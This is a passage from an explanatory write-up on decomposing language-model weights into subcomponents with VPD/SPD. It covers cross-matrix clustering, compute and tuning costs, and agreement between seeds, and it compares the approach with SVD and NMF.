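The hand edit needed no labelled examples, but finding the subcomponent had required decomposing the whole model. The researchers acknowledge they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. They also didn't try the same edit on a singular direction, so it's unclear how much VPD's choice of directions contributed to the result.

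### Joining subcomponents across matrices

Each subcomponent lies in one matrix, so VPD needs a further step to recover a mechanism that spans several. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups when this shortens the total description, measured much as in APD. For a group that is important on s tokens, the cost is

s × (log₂k + αr)

where k is the number of groups, r is the total rank of the group, and α sets the cost of each rank. Merging two subcomponents saves an index whenever both are important, but adds an unneeded rank whenever only one is.

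Suppose there are 10,000 groups and two subcomponents are important equally often. If each is important on half of the tokens where the other is, merging them is worthwhile only when α is below about 6.6. If the overlap is 90 per cent, merging is worthwhile up to an α of about 60. The value of α therefore strongly affects what counts as one mechanism, and the team did not tune it carefully.

They seldom used the resulting groups, because most subcomponents already made sense individually. One group in their analysis joined a subcomponent of the second layer's value matrix with two from the third layer's, all of which respond to opening angle brackets. The procedure only counts subcomponents that are important at the same token, so it would miss an induction head whose query and key subcomponents always act at different tokens. VPD evaluates subcomponents using losses that account for all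 later layers, but the evidence that it can assemble whole mechanisms across layers still comes mostly from toy networks.

### What the decomposition costs

VPD estimates importance with a transformer that sees the activations entering all 24 matrices. Going by its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used for the model. If compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, this transformer alone took about twice as much compute to train as the model did. SVD of all 24 matrices takes seconds on an ordinary computer and needs no text.

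The method also needs tuning. The penalty on importance is among the most sensitive settings. Too high a penalty makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct the model poorly, while too low a penalty leaves too many subcomponents active at once. The learning rates of the decomposition and of the optimiser that chooses worst-case masks usually need extensive tuning too. SPD was easier to tune than APD on toy networks, but we can't infer from that how much tuning a large model would need.

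The experiments in these two papers use models of up to 67 million parameters, though other researchers have applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 Small. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) presents a version intended to scale further. It describes each mechanism by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the function that determines when it matters. An SVD term has the two directions but no such function.

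### Is there one right decomposition?

Language models lack the known answer that researchers can compare a decomposition with in toy networks, so one indirect check is to repeat the training with different random seeds. Researchers matched each subcomponent to its most similar counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for input directions and 0.48 for output directions, compared with 0.13 before training. It was 0.28 for the two directions together. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more similar between runs, at 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for those that span layers.

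The low agreement could mean that VPD often fails to find the right parts. The researchers also consider it possible that a network has many equally good decompositions and no single set of true mechanisms. SVD returns the same terms every time, apart from the signs of vectors and tied singular values, but only because its mathematical constraints determine them. Repeatability therefore isn't enough to identify mechanisms, but without it, treating any one VPD subcomponent as a fixed part of the model is risky.

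Deciding what counts as simple is also difficult. VPD favours rank-one parts that are rarely important, but the team has no general measure of how simple the resulting computation is.

### Comparison with SVD and NMF

Neither *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* nor *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* runs SVD or NMF on the same network. The VPD paper likens its method to SVD and uses SVD to describe what each head's OV matrix reads and writes, but it tests its decomposition against transcoders and trained adapters. The methods differ as follows:

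| | SVD | NMF | SPD and VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | At most the rank | Chosen in advance; can exceed the rank | Upper limit chosen in advance; can exceed the rank, and surplus parts fall out of use |
| Orthogonality | Required | Not required, but at least one side must be non-negative | Not required |
| Use of data | None to find the parts | None to find the parts | Needed to find the parts |
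| Cost | Seconds for a small model | Usually a short optimisation | A long training run with a second network |
| Reach across layers | One matrix, or a product or stack of several | One matrix, or a product or stack of several | Each part lies in one matrix, but its effect on the final output counts; clustering can join parts |

The toy networks give a strong reason to prefer SPD to SVD when features are in superposition and mostly occur one at a time. The evidence is weaker for language models, because neither paper applies VPD's tests to singular directions. One could hold the singular directions of the 67-million-parameter model fixed, train only the estimates of their importance, and count how many directions an average token needs to reach the same loss under the same masks. If the number were close to 205, most of VPD's benefit would come from estimating importance, and SVD's directions,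 which take much less compute to find, would do nearly as well.
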